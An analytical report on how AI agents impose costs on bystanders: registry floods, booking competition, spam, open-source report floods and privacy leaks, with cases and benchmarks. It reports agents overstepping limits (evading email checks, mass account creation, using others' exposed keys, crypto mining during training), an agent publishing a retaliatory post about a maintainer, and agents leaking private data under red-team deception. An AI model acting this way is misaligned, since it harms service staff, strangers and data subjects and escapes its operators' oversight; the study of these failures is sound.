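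Real services have many servers and keep ready-made copies of popular pages, and some can rent extra machines within minutes. These measures reduce the delay but cost money. In the example, getting back to 50 milliseconds takes capacity for 115 requests a second instead of 100. The service pays for the extra 15 and passes the cost on to its customers or donors.

### The RubyGems flood

RubyGems is the public registry where Ruby programmers publish and download packages of code. On 11 and 12 May 2026 it received more than 2,000 junk packages. Its operators stopped accepting new users on 12 May and described the traffic as a DDoS, a flood of requests from many sources that makes a service unusable. The next day they reported that the flood had stopped and that they had removed more than 500 malicious packages. New users could sign up again on 16 May.

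*OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the packages were collecting meeting calendars and agendas from the websites of three London councils, including Lambeth. This puzzled the security companies that examined the packages, because the information was already public and it was hard to see why anyone would attack a software registry to get it.

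Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems*, attributed the packages to agents that OpenAI was running internally. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and fifteen gave "oai" as their author. An AI-text detector classed the samples they tried as entirely AI-generated. That evidence is circumstantial, since anyone can put "oai" in a name. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds it more convincing that the packages and the agents that had been posting on disused wikis fetched similar files by similar means. OpenAI had already confirmed that those agents were its own.

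OpenAI then confirmed much of the story in a statement to Reuters, reported in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026). It said its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet and to "carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". It added that this appeared to be part of a training run and that it was still investigating. It did not say how many of the 2,000 packages came from its agents.

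Adlam's *RubyGems May Attack* reports that the registry issued a statement on the day the researchers published, saying it could not establish from its own evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible for the flood. Kitts and colleagues had also found attempts to steal users' access keys, but RubyGems said it had found no sign that these succeeded. The attribution therefore rests on the researchers' analysis and OpenAI's admission.

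OpenAI uses "benign" to describe the tasks, and looking up a council's calendar is benign. A check of the finished work would show a correct list of meetings, but not the people who couldn't open an account that week or the staff who had to deal with the flood.

The load on those staff was probably a bigger problem than the load on the machines. Two thousand uploads in two days is about 42 an hour, which is very little for a server, although the uploads may have been only part of the traffic. If checking a package takes five minutes, checking 2,000 takes 167 hours of staff time, and hiring more staff takes much longer than renting more servers. Closing registration reduced the number of new packages to a level the staff could manage.

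The closure protected existing users, who could still install and publish packages throughout, as Adlam notes, but newcomers could not sign up. The attack also took up staff time. Early on, a member of the security team wrote that they had been working on it for hours. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* reported that sign-ups would probably stay closed until the team had tightened its limits on account creation and set up a firewall for the site. There seem to be no published figures for the hours of work or the number of people turned away.

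RubyGems noticed the harm at once, unlike the stranger in the gym case, who may never have learned of it, but it did not know who was responsible or how to contact them. The agents returned with five more packages in late May and another 83 within three hours on 18 June, so whatever the registry did in May had not reached the people who could have stopped them. Willison writes that if OpenAI hadn't told RubyGems before September, then OpenAI either still couldn't find the episode in its own logs or had found it and not disclosed it. According to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), OpenAI later reviewed its agents' outside activity, and the first cases it set out to report to those affected included ones where agents had impaired an online service.

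### How much traffic comes from agents

The RubyGems and Vanderbilt cases were found by chance, and they give little idea of how much load agents cause overall. The figures quoted most often describe crawlers rather than agents. Crawlers are programs that copy web pages in bulk, often to collect training data for AI models. A crawler has no user waiting for a result, so its operator can slow it down without failing anybody's request.

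The best-known figures come from the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, which reported in April 2025 that bots made about 35% of page views on its sites but at least 65% of the traffic that was most expensive to serve. If both percentages count requests in the same way, a bot's page view was about three and a half times as likely as a person's to be expensive. This is because people mostly read popular pages, which Wikimedia stores close to its readers, while crawlers read everything, including obscure pages that its central servers have to fetch. Wikimedia's bandwidth use for images and video had also grown by half over the previous year or so, which it attributed largely to crawlers collecting training data.

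These numbers show that automated reading can impose costs on a charity, but they don't measure how much agents add. Research agents may well be expensive for the same reason, since people tend to ask for help with obscure pages rather than popular ones.

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, separates visits that AI systems make in response to a user's request from crawling for training. According to its review of 2025, user-requested visits grew more than fifteenfold during the year, though crawling for training was still much larger. The user-requested category is only a rough guide to agent traffic. It includes chatbots that open one page to answer one question, and it can miss agents that operate an ordinary web browser, because their visits look like a person's.

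Investigators can find agents that such counts miss by working backwards from traces. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports on an investigation by Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company. The investigation found that OpenAI's agents had taken data, most of it public, from 55 websites between March and 20 September 2026, including those of the Mayo Clinic, the International Energy Agency and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The list of sites is evidence of how widely one company's agents ranged, but it doesn't measure load because it doesn't show how many requests each site received or whether any of them slowed down.

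The total number of requests is hard to see when they are spread across many sites. If a task sends 200 requests to each of 55 sites, no site has much reason to investigate, and only the operator can see all 11,000.

### Places, accounts and computing time

A slow service recovers when the traffic stops, but a place in a class is unavailable to others once someone has taken it. Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. Bookings, limited stock and computing time are all rival, so an agent that is good at getting them for its principal takes them before other people can.

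If 100 gym members want the 20 places in a class and none of them uses an agent, each has a 20% chance of getting in. If ten members use agents that book the moment places open, those ten always get in, and the other 90 compete for the remaining ten places, so their chance falls to 11%. If twenty members use agents, the other 80 have no chance. If all 100 use agents, each has a 20% chance again, but they are all paying for an agent, and the gym's website must handle a burst of requests whenever booking opens.

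The agents may change who gets into the class, even though it has 20 people in it throughout. Somebody always misses out when demand exceeds supply, and a person who books early takes a place that someone else wanted, just as an agent does. But when booking meant getting up at six, the people who bothered were mostly those who really wanted the class. With an agent, trying takes almost no effort, so a member who is only mildly interested competes on equal terms with one who has been looking forward to it all week.

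When agents reserve more places than their users need, some places go unused. Suppose ten people each ask an agent to find a restaurant for Saturday, and each agent holds three tables so that its user can choose later. Each user sees a helpful list of options, but together the agents are holding 30 tables for ten parties. If they release the other 20 an hour before dinner, the restaurants will have turned people away and will still have empty tables.

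People who lose out this way usually can't tell that an agent was involved. The website shows them that the class is full, as it would on many days without an agent. Often no particular person lost the place, because any of a hundred people might have got it. The gym's waitlist was unusual because its order showed exactly whose place the agent had cancelled.

This also makes it harder to decide what counts as a side effect. As with Bird's request, asking for one of the last seats already means that somebody else loses out, and agents would be useless if they refused all such requests. A reasonable test is whether the agent followed the same rules as everyone else. An agent that books at the first permitted moment passes this test, but one that opens extra accounts to get round a limit of one place per person, or holds places the user is unlikely to want, fails it. The test depends on the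 rules being sensible, and many booking rules were written when people had to make each booking themselves.

An agent that uses someone else's account or access key can also leave less for the owner. DeGraff found that the agents in the Vanderbilt case had been searching the web for access keys that people had left exposed, and had used them to get data from the FBI's crime statistics site. The data was public, and the researchers stressed that the agents had only got round restrictions on bots. But such keys usually come with a limit, such as a number of requests per hour, and the agent's requests count towards the owner's limit. If the owner's own program then stops working, they will probably look for a bug.

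The best-known case of an agent taking computing time comes from *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an AI agent called ROME. A team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba trained ROME to carry out tasks with software tools. During training, the agent used some of the processors the team had provided to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations in return for digital coins. Its instructions did not mention mining. The researchers describe the behaviour as a side effect of letting an agent use tools freely while training rewarded it for results.

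The mining took processors away from training and raised the team's running costs, so the loss fell on the principal and operator rather than on a third party. The team also had the means to find it. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team at first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a break-in from outside, but then compared the times of the alerts with its training records and found that the traffic coincided with periods when the agent was calling tools and running code.

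The report gives few details of how much capacity the agent used, and mining coins would not obviously have helped it with any task. The case is therefore weak evidence that agents tend to gather resources because resources are useful for almost any goal. It is better evidence about detection, because a separate network monitor revealed mining that had not shown up in the reward for completing tasks. A university department where many groups share a cluster might have no such monitor. If an agent there took a tenth of the processors, each group's jobs would take about 11% longer, and the groups might blame each other.

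### Limits and prices

An obvious objection is that service operators should protect their own systems. They know their capacity, can refuse requests, and have dealt with badly behaved software for decades. On this view, an operator who gives away something scarce without a limit or a price is mainly to blame when the supply runs out.

Limits work well against agents that identify themselves and respect a refusal. In the queue example, holding the agents to 5 requests a second instead of 15 keeps the mean delay at 67 milliseconds instead of 200. The agents' work takes about three times as long, which a user who isn't waiting for the result may not notice. Waiting longer after each refusal helps even more. An agent that retries every second for an hour makes 3,600 attempts, but only 12 if it starts with a one-second wait and doubles it after each failure.

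A limit per account or per address fails when accounts and addresses are easy to get. Kitts and colleagues found that the agents got past RubyGems' email confirmation and opened a large number of accounts. Asymmetric Security also found attempts to create accounts and to route requests through other companies' services. A limit can then shift the load to a bystander without reducing it. The agents in the Vanderbilt case left their FBI queries in the logs of a university that was not involved.

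One advantage of prices is that users see their bills even when they can't see the delays their agents cause strangers. In the queue example, the right price for a request is the value of the waiting it causes for others. If people value their time at 20 dollars an hour, 1,000 requests should cost about 3 cents when requests are arriving at 30 a second, 1.10 dollars at 80 a second and 21 dollars at 95. An agent with a budget would then have a reason to wait until night, when the system is less busy, and a user billed 21 dollars would have a reason to check what the agent had been doing.

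Such a price would have to change from minute to minute, and it would apply to everyone, because a person's request delays others just as much as an agent's does. Many services exist so that people can use them without paying. Charging only agents avoids this problem, but the service then has to tell them apart from people, and agents that hide what they are would avoid the charge. Cloudflare began testing a system in July 2025 that lets websites charge AI crawlers for each request. It suits companies that want to be recognised and have money to spend, so it fits a large AI developer better than an open-source agent on somebody's laptop.

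If the gym auctions its 20 places, the advantage goes to members with more money instead of those with fast agents. A lottery gives neither group an advantage. The gym could accept requests for a day and then draw 20 names, which would give each of the 100 members a 20% chance, with or without an agent, and would prevent the morning rush on the website. The draw is fair only if nobody can enter twice, which is harder for a concert hall selling to the public to ensure than for a gym that knows its members. Since 2016, US law has banned using software to get round ticket sellers' purchase limits, but the ban helps only when someone can find out who ran the software.

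These defences largely burden people who didn't cause the problem. RubyGems kept newcomers out for the several days it took to tighten its limits. Stricter checks also catch researchers with harmless scripts, people who rely on automated tools because of a disability, and students who share one network address with their whole university. A large company can hire someone to manage the defences, but that is presumably not an option for the high-school teacher, also in Nolan's article, whose chemistry wiki received close to 30 edits from agents between May and July.

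Limiting requests would often take less work for the operator than for the sites. One operator can cap the number of requests its agents make for each task, and the cap protects all 55 sites, including those that have never heard of the company. The operator can also see that a thousand requests from a hundred accounts belong to the same job, which the sites have to guess. It doesn't know how busy each site is, so the sites would still have to publish how much traffic they can handle. Many already do, in a file that lists which pages automated visitors should avoid and sometimes how long they should wait between requests. Following it slows the operator's agents, and customers will notice the delay sooner than they notice that a registry has stopped admitting unknown visitors.

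## Unrequested messages and posts

An email puts almost no load on the server that delivers it. It mainly takes up the time of the person who opens it, which, unlike server capacity, can't be increased when traffic rises.

### Why agents send too many messages

Suppose someone asks an agent to find paid work writing short articles. The agent emails 10,000 people, and one of them gives it a job for 20 dollars. If each email costs 0.05 cents to write and send, the user spends 5 dollars and gains 15 dollars overall. If each recipient takes 20 seconds to open, skim and delete the email, the recipients together lose 200,000 seconds, or about 56 hours. At 20 dollars an hour, that time is worth about 1,100 dollars. The client may also gain from the article, but would have to value it at over 1,000 dollars more than its price to make up for the loss.

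The user sees the job and the $5 bill, but not the time recipients lose. People who delete an email rarely tell the sender, who cannot know from their silence whether they were bored, furious or on holiday. Each recipient also has little reason to complain, because writing back would take longer than the 20 seconds they have already lost.

With these numbers, the user gains from emailing strangers if at least one email in 40,000 leads to a job. When the recipients' time is also counted, about one in 180 must lead to a job for the emails to be worth sending. Between those two rates, the user gains from sending more emails, but people as a whole lose.

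### The iLands emails

iLands is a platform where people can create AI agents that act on the internet by themselves. In September 2026, Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, reported that these agents had been emailing journalists, lawyers and academics for weeks to offer small services for money. One offered to fact-check an article for 20 dollars, and another to describe what street-view maps show. The earnings can pay for the computing power the agents need to keep running. In theory the people who set them up could also make a profit.

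*AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes an agent that wrote to the news site Futurism looking for work. The agent said that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first 20 dollars, had received no orders in 26 days, and needed work to survive because every action drained its budget. A sales pitch is weak evidence of the sender's finances. But if this one was accurate, the agent had a reason to keep writing to strangers even though its messages brought in no orders, and the time recipients spent on them benefited no one.

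Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who works on AI consciousness, told Koebler that he had received roughly 40 of these emails in a week. Nearly all began by mentioning his research. Some only asked questions, but most asked for a donation or paid work. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), the freelance writer Ernie Smith describes getting more than a dozen in three days, while Futurism counted a little over a dozen in six weeks. Sebo's total is probably near the high end, since people who get one odd email don't usually announce it. At 20 seconds each, his 40 emails would take about 13 minutes to delete. That is a nuisance for one person, and the lost time is large only when added up over everyone who got them.

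The founder of iLands, Kaixin Tang, apologised to Sebo and wrote that the company's own review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. If that is right, nobody decided to send Sebo 40 emails, and they were a side effect of many separate attempts to earn money. But the company had built a system in which agents needed income and could write to strangers, so it could have expected a lot of begging letters. Tang accepted that the burden on recipients was just as real whether or not anyone had directed the emails.

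### Many agents, one inbox

Agents can overwhelm a recipient even if each one sends only a few messages. iLands said in August that more than 700 of its agents had their own accounts on X. Suppose 700 agents each email five strangers a week. If they choose at random from 10,000 people, most of those people get no email that week, but if they all choose from the same 100 well-known people, each person gets an average of 35.

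Agents looking for someone to talk to about AI consciousness will tend to find the same few professors, especially if the agents run on similar models and use the same search engines. Choosing a suitable recipient makes a single email less annoying, but makes it more likely that the same person will receive many of them.

A stricter limit on each agent barely helps. Cutting it from five emails a week to four still leaves each of the 100 recipients with 28 a week. A limit on each recipient works much better. If iLands had limited its agents to a combined one email per person per week, Sebo would have received one instead of 40. The platform has to enforce this limit because no agent has a record of what the other 699 have sent. Tang said iLands was still reviewing limits on sending rates, checks for duplicates across agents and ways for people to stop all contact.

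In the meantime, iLands added an unsubscribe link, and Koebler confirmed that people could use it to refuse all email from the platform. This helps someone in Sebo's position, and the company can count how many people were annoyed enough to click. But the link can't prevent the first email. In the invented example, 10,000 people got one email each, so a link would save none of the 56 hours. If they all spent ten seconds unsubscribing, they would lose another 28 hours. Someone who got one email from each of 50 platforms would have to unsubscribe 50 times.

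### What Chris Boyd could see

The North Carolina engineer whose OpenClaw agent flooded his and his wife's phones with messages at first used it to send himself a news digest at 5:30 every morning, according to The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents*, a reprint of the Bloomberg story.

The more than 500 messages include only those that reached the couple, and the story gives no number for messages to other contacts. Boyd could presumably have found those in his own account, but he couldn't see how long each person spent puzzling over a strange text. It may well have been longer than 20 seconds, since people pay more attention to someone they know than to a stranger's sales pitch.

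OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Bloomberg that the software was unfinished and meant for technically skilled people who understand its risks. Boyd was such a person, and he later patched the program himself. But a warning to users does not protect people like his contacts, who had not chosen to run the software.

### The review time of open-source maintainers

Maintainers of open-source software usually let anyone send in bug reports or changes, and checking one takes far longer than deleting an email. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation, quoted in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), said a report takes two to eight hours of unplanned work. He estimated that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, and said some now get hundreds at once. The RubyGems staff who had to deal with 2,000 junk packages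 faced the same problem, since the packages took less effort to send than to check.

The best-documented example is curl, a tool for transferring data. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes that it has perhaps thirty billion installations (*The pressure*, daniel.haxx.se). From 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, which paid over $100,000 in total for reports of 87 genuine security flaws. In earlier years more than 15% of reports identified real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did.

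At that average reward, even a report with a 1% chance of being right is worth about 11 dollars to whoever submits it. If an AI model can write one for a dollar, it pays to submit a hundred. The maintainers would need 200 hours to check them, at two hours each.

Stenberg tried other measures before the bounty payments ended on 31 January 2026. LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software, reports that he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also banned people, but they could open a new account the next day.

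Many of these reports came from people who chose to send what a chatbot had written, so the case is only partly about agents. It was also unusual at the time. According to figures from HackerOne, which ran the bounty, reports to comparable projects such as Ruby and Rails had stayed flat or fallen slightly. But people using agents such as OpenClaw no longer need to read the report or press send. Robinson said many submitters could no longer answer maintainers' questions about the flaws they had supposedly found.

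Ending the payments removed much of the junk but didn't reduce the work for long. By April 2026, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% of them described real vulnerabilities (Stenberg, *High-Quality Chaos*, daniel.haxx.se, 2026). Many of the rest identified ordinary bugs. When Stenberg asked informally, maintainers of Firefox, Git, the Linux kernel and more than twenty other projects said they saw the same trend. In October, curl received about ten reports a day for several days, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. At two hours each, that is about 20 hours of work a day for a security team that had seven members a year earlier (Stenberg, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, 2025).

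Even useful messages can overload people. A correct report of a security flaw protects many users and may well be worth a day of somebody's time. The sender sees a confirmed finding, but the maintainers still have to verify the flaw, write a patch and explain it to the public. People with similar tools also find the same flaw and report it separately, so maintainers spend time reading duplicates that make nobody safer.

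The maintainers learned what work the vulnerability reports had displaced when they stopped accepting them for the month of July 2026. Stenberg recalls in *What the bliss taught us* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) that within days they were reviewing contributions that had been waiting, returning to neglected code and filling gaps in the documentation. The people sending reports could not have seen that this work was being neglected. The pause may also have done harm, since attackers could have used flaws that nobody was able to report. Stenberg thought this unlikely but said it was too early to know.

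From 26 October, curl handled reports of minor flaws in public so that outsiders could help with them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, attributes this change entirely to the flood. The project also limited each contributor to two proposed code changes at a time, though this does not cap the total from all contributors. By December, curl had more first-time authors than in any previous year, many of them helped by AI. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*, calls this great, but says he now has to spend more time reviewing.

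Reports that a project has asked for are easier to handle. The curl project signed up for a free scanning service from Anthropic, and in November it received a single email about 45 suspected vulnerabilities. They came with instructions for reproducing them and often a suggested patch, according to Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. By 14 November, the team had confirmed five and judged almost all the others to be ordinary bugs, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*. Another 25 reports, all of low severity, arrived just before a release, and the team put them off until afterwards.

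### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Maintainers of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts, required a human to be involved in any new code and to understand it. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission. The agent then researched him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity, as Shambaugh (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

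The rule made the code quick to reject, but preparing the task had taken more work. In a second post, Shambaugh explained that he had set the task aside for beginners and had spent longer describing and measuring the improvement than it would have taken to make it himself. If he had accepted the code, the agent's operator would have seen a successful contribution, and a beginner would have lost a chance to learn. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to use.

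In an anonymous statement quoted in Shambaugh's *The Operator Came Forward*, the operator describes telling the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and to keep a blog so that they could read about its work instead of getting messages. When the agent reported someone's comment, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator said they hadn't read the attack before it was posted. After hearing about the bad reaction, they told the agent to act more professionally, and left it running for six days after the post appeared.

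Nobody can check this account. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. If the operator ordered the post, it was the assigned task, not a side effect. If the account is true, the operator chose to find out what the agent had told people only afterward, and then did little about it.

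A public post can do more damage than an unwanted email, because the person it concerns can't delete it. The post about Shambaugh stayed up even after the agent apologised. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog.

### Whether filters can solve this again

Spam has been around for more than three decades (Axios, 2026), and Koebler writes that Google and other email providers had largely solved it. They will probably adapt to agents as they did to earlier senders.

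Filters only had to catch enough spam to make it unprofitable. If a filter stops 99% of the emails in the invented example, the sender has to pay for 100 to get one delivered. Each delivered email then costs 5 cents but brings in only 0.2 cents on average, so the sender gives up.

Mass email is easy to catch partly because thousands of people get the same text. Once some of them report it, a filter can recognise the other copies. An agent can write each email separately, which costs more but gives the filter less repeated text to match and may get more replies. The numbers below are also invented.

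| | Same text for everyone | Individually written |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of writing and sending one email | 0.05 cents | 1 cent |
| Share that gets past the filter | 1% | 50% |
| Cost per delivered email | 5 cents | 2 cents |
| Delivered emails per 20-dollar job | 10,000 | 500 |
| Income per delivered email | 0.2 cents | 4 cents |
| Recipient's time per delivered email | 11 cents | 11 cents |

Here the individually written email earns the sender 2 cents and costs the recipient 11 cents. The sender would lose money again if the spam filter caught more than three quarters of these emails.

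Filters can also use information other than the text. The iLands emails that Smith received came from a single domain, and many of those sent to Futurism were labeled in the subject line as written by an AI agent, so a simple rule could block them. An agent that uses its owner's email account is harder to stop, because years of ordinary correspondence have made that address look trustworthy. Similarly, Boyd's contacts were unlikely to have blocked his number in advance.

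Filtering is harder still for curl, where about one report in six has described a real vulnerability and most of the work is finding it. AI may take over some of this work. curl already uses AI tools to help review code, though its maintainers still check every contribution themselves. People have also suggested charging a small fee for each report, but Stenberg decided against it for now because international payments and refunds would create more work and a fee would deter some people who had found real flaws.

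Individually written messages from agents also make personal detail a weaker sign that the sender made an effort. An email that discussed Sebo's research used to suggest that someone had read it. If five people a week sent him such emails and agents added 40 more, only one in nine would come from a person. He could read all 45 or filter out strangers who open by praising his work. The filter would save him a few minutes a week, but a student who had read his work might never get an answer.

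## Disclosure of other people's data

An agent's message can also harm someone who never receives it. Suppose Tom asks his agent to move Thursday's project meeting because his colleague Priya can't come. The agent searches his mail, finds Priya's message telling him about her chemotherapy, and writes to the six other people attending: "Priya has chemotherapy on Thursday, so could we meet on Monday instead?" All six agree to the change.

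Tom sees that the meeting has moved to Monday, and Priya sees a new time in her calendar. But six people, two of whom work for a client, have also learned that Priya has cancer.

Unlike Bird, who couldn't look into the gym's records, Tom could find out what happened by checking his own sent folder. But he has little reason to open the email, and he would find a polite, accurate sentence about something he already knew. An agent that sends thirty emails a day saves him little time if he reads them all. The recipients are unlikely to complain, since the explanation was useful to them. It may have made them agree more readily, which would mean the disclosure improved Tom's result.

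Priya may never find out, since nothing of hers is missing. If a client wishes her a quick recovery a month later, she will realise that somebody talked, and will probably suspect Tom of gossiping. Tom can move the meeting back to Thursday, but he couldn't undo the harm even if he knew about it, because six people would still remember what they learned about her.

### What makes a disclosure inappropriate

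Priya had told Tom about her illness, so the problem is where the information went next. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity (2004), whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting it came from. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may well share with a doctor but would not expect a bank's loan officer to have.

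The theory describes each flow of information by five features. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists them as the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which the sender shares it).

| | Priya's email to Tom | The agent's email |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Priya | Tom's agent, in his name |
| Recipient | Tom | Four colleagues and two clients |
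| Subject | Priya | Priya |
| Type of information | Her medical treatment | Her medical treatment |
| Terms | In confidence, to explain an absence | Without asking her |

Changing one feature can change whether the disclosure is appropriate. "Priya can't make Thursday" is a different type of information, and would have been enough to move the meeting. If the recipient were the person arranging Priya's sick leave, mentioning the treatment would probably be fine. If Priya had asked Tom to let the team know, the terms would allow telling the four colleagues but perhaps not the clients. If the chemotherapy were Tom's, he could decide whom to tell. The sender matters least here, because the same email would have breached Priya's confidence if Tom had typed it himself.

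Contextual integrity doesn't supply the norms for sharing information, and people disagree about them. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to decide which facts an agent should withhold in a benchmark of office tasks. A person then checked a sample and agreed with the model on about 94% of the 157 facts marked as private. Disagreements included whether hotel staff may learn a guest's preferences and whether a bank manager should know what a withdrawal is for. Most cases seem clear enough to use in a test, at least to one annotator.

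The terms are often the hardest feature for an agent to get right because people rarely write them down, and even writing them down may not help. In some test cases in *PrivacyPeek* (2026), the sensitive text had a label such as "confidential" and a note restricting it to one role. The label raised leakage by at least 3% for five agents and lowered it by that much for only three. If Priya had written "please keep this to yourself", Tom would have understood, but his agent might still have passed it on.

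### Leaks in a two-week trial

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up a group of OpenClaw agents with email accounts, file storage and access to Discord, a group-chat service. Each agent had an owner, who configured it and controlled its permissions. Anyone else who dealt with it was a non-owner. Someone like Priya, who never contacts the agent, is neither. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in early 2026 trying to make the agents misbehave.

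The largest disclosures went to people who did not own the agents. One of them told an agent called Ash that he urgently needed some lost emails. Ash gave him a file listing the senders and subject lines of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him. When he asked for the contents, Ash sent him the full text of nine emails that had nothing to do with him. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give a non-owner the social security number in an email, but then sent the whole email, including the number, a bank account and medical details. The researchers had planted this data, so no real person lost anything.

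In both cases, the person asking had misled the agent. This cause differs from the one in Tom's email, where everyone was honest, and it calls for different defences, such as checking who is asking.

Some of the smaller leaks are closer to Priya's case because nobody had tried to extract the information. A researcher gave Ash a secret, and Ash said it would "reply silently via email only". It then posted the reply in a public Discord channel, which revealed that the secret existed, but not what it was. The next day, when its owner asked for a post summarising the previous day, Ash published a long account of the episode on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Ash also published researchers' names without their consent. A third agent, Doug, refused to arrange a meeting between a stranger and its owner, but disclosed the owner's private email address.

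Hiding an agent's reasoning did not prevent such leaks. Many AI models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and OpenClaw can keep those steps out of the chat. Shapira and colleagues found that sensitive information still got out through files the agents wrote, summaries of what their tools had returned, and messages posted in the wrong place. The agents did not reliably keep track of who could see which channel. Tom's agent could therefore leave the chemotherapy out of its email and still write "moved because of Priya's chemo" in the shared calendar entry. Tom would find nothing wrong with the email if he read it.

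The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often, because its participants were looking for failures and it did not try to estimate rates.

### How often agents pass on too much

Benchmarks can measure how often agents disclose sensitive information, because they give many agents the same tasks. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on working copies of a discussion forum, an online shop and GitLab, a site where programmers share code. Each of the 246 tasks came with an invented document, such as a chat log, that contained both information the agent needed and sensitive information it didn't need. An AI judge then checked every action for the sensitive information.

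In one task, an agent had to comment on a proposed code change after reading a conversation between colleagues. The conversation also mentioned that a colleague, Rachel, would soon be away. The agent approved the change, as instructed, but also mentioned Rachel's absence in its comment. Across six models from 2024, agents leaked information in 10% to 46% of tasks.

Newer benchmarks are harder. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 agents everyday requests in a simulated workspace with six apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a to-do list. In one run, an agent put confidential personnel information about three people who reported to its user into a status update for a peer. Guo and colleagues tested even newer models on tasks across 11 applications. In their main example, a recruiting coordinator asks for an update on job candidates, and the agent tells the hiring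 manager about one candidate's 2017 criminal record. The manager is entitled to know how the application is going, but not to see the background check.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested models that remember facts from earlier conversations. The models were asked to write messages to doctors, landlords, employers and others on behalf of ten invented users, with an average of 147 remembered facts per user.

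| Test | Tasks | Leakage | Whose information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zharmagambetov and colleagues | 246 on three websites | 10–46% of tasks | Users and others, not separated |
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | About 45 messages for each of 10 users | 15–69% of facts, at least once | Users only |
| Goel and Gurevych | 117 in a six-app workspace | 14–98% of tasks | Users and others, not separated |
| Guo and colleagues | 936 across 11 applications | 33–94% of tasks | Subject recorded, but no separate rates |

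The higher figures for newer agents come from tests that selected for leaks, so they don't show that agents have become less careful. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak, and worded many of them to invite too much detail. Goel and Gurevych used an automated search that favoured requests on which agents leaked. Leakage in an ordinary office is probably lower, though people do ask their assistants for a "complete" update, which also invites too much detail.

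The tests give better evidence that finishing a task is a poor sign of whether an agent leaked data. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, every agent completed at least 93% of its tasks. An agent using Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 99% and leaked data in 94.4%, so it must have done both in at least 93%. The most careful agent, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, did both in at least 30%. The agents that Goel and Gurevych found to be good at their tasks leaked data in 14% to 98% of the tasks they didn't refuse. A user who chose between those agents by results alone could easily pick one of those that leak most often.

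Agents seem to leak data partly because a fuller message looks more helpful. In tests by Zharmagambetov and colleagues, at least one model leaked data in 89 of 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, but only one of 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) warns that training a model to be more helpful can make it leak more, for example by leading it to mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

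### Why a low rate is not enough

Once somebody knows about Priya's illness, later discretion doesn't help her much. If an agent mentions it with probability $p$ in each message about her, the probability that it has mentioned it at least once after $n$ messages is $1-(1-p)^n$. At 2% per message, that is 33% after 20 messages and 55% after 40.

Mireshghallah and colleagues built their measure around this accumulation. It is the share of a user's facts that the model reveals at least once in a task where it shouldn't, given $n$ attempts at each task:

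$$\text{Violation@}n=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\ \max_{t\in T_a,\ i\le n}R(y_{t,i},a).$$

Among the facts that GPT-5 should have withheld in at least one task, the share it wrongly revealed at least once rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. When the model attempted each task five times, the share reached 25.1%. Different attempts at the same task revealed different facts, so a user who saw no leak in one message would learn little about the next.

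### Whose information leaks

None of the four tests reports how often agents leak facts about people other than the user. Mireshghallah and colleagues count every fact as the user's own, although one of their example life events, a spouse's infidelity, also concerns the spouse. Zharmagambetov and colleagues put the names of other people in a chat on the same kind of list as the user's card number.

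The term "third party leakage" can obscure whose data was leaked. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) reports a "3rd party leakage rate" of 31.9% for emails written by Gemini, which measures leakage to third parties, regardless of whom the information is about. The leaked facts included the names of family members, so some of the information was also about third parties.

Guo and colleagues could probably fill the gap by using data they already have to test whether agents guard their users' information better than other people's. They record whom each protected fact concerns and which people the agent was working for.

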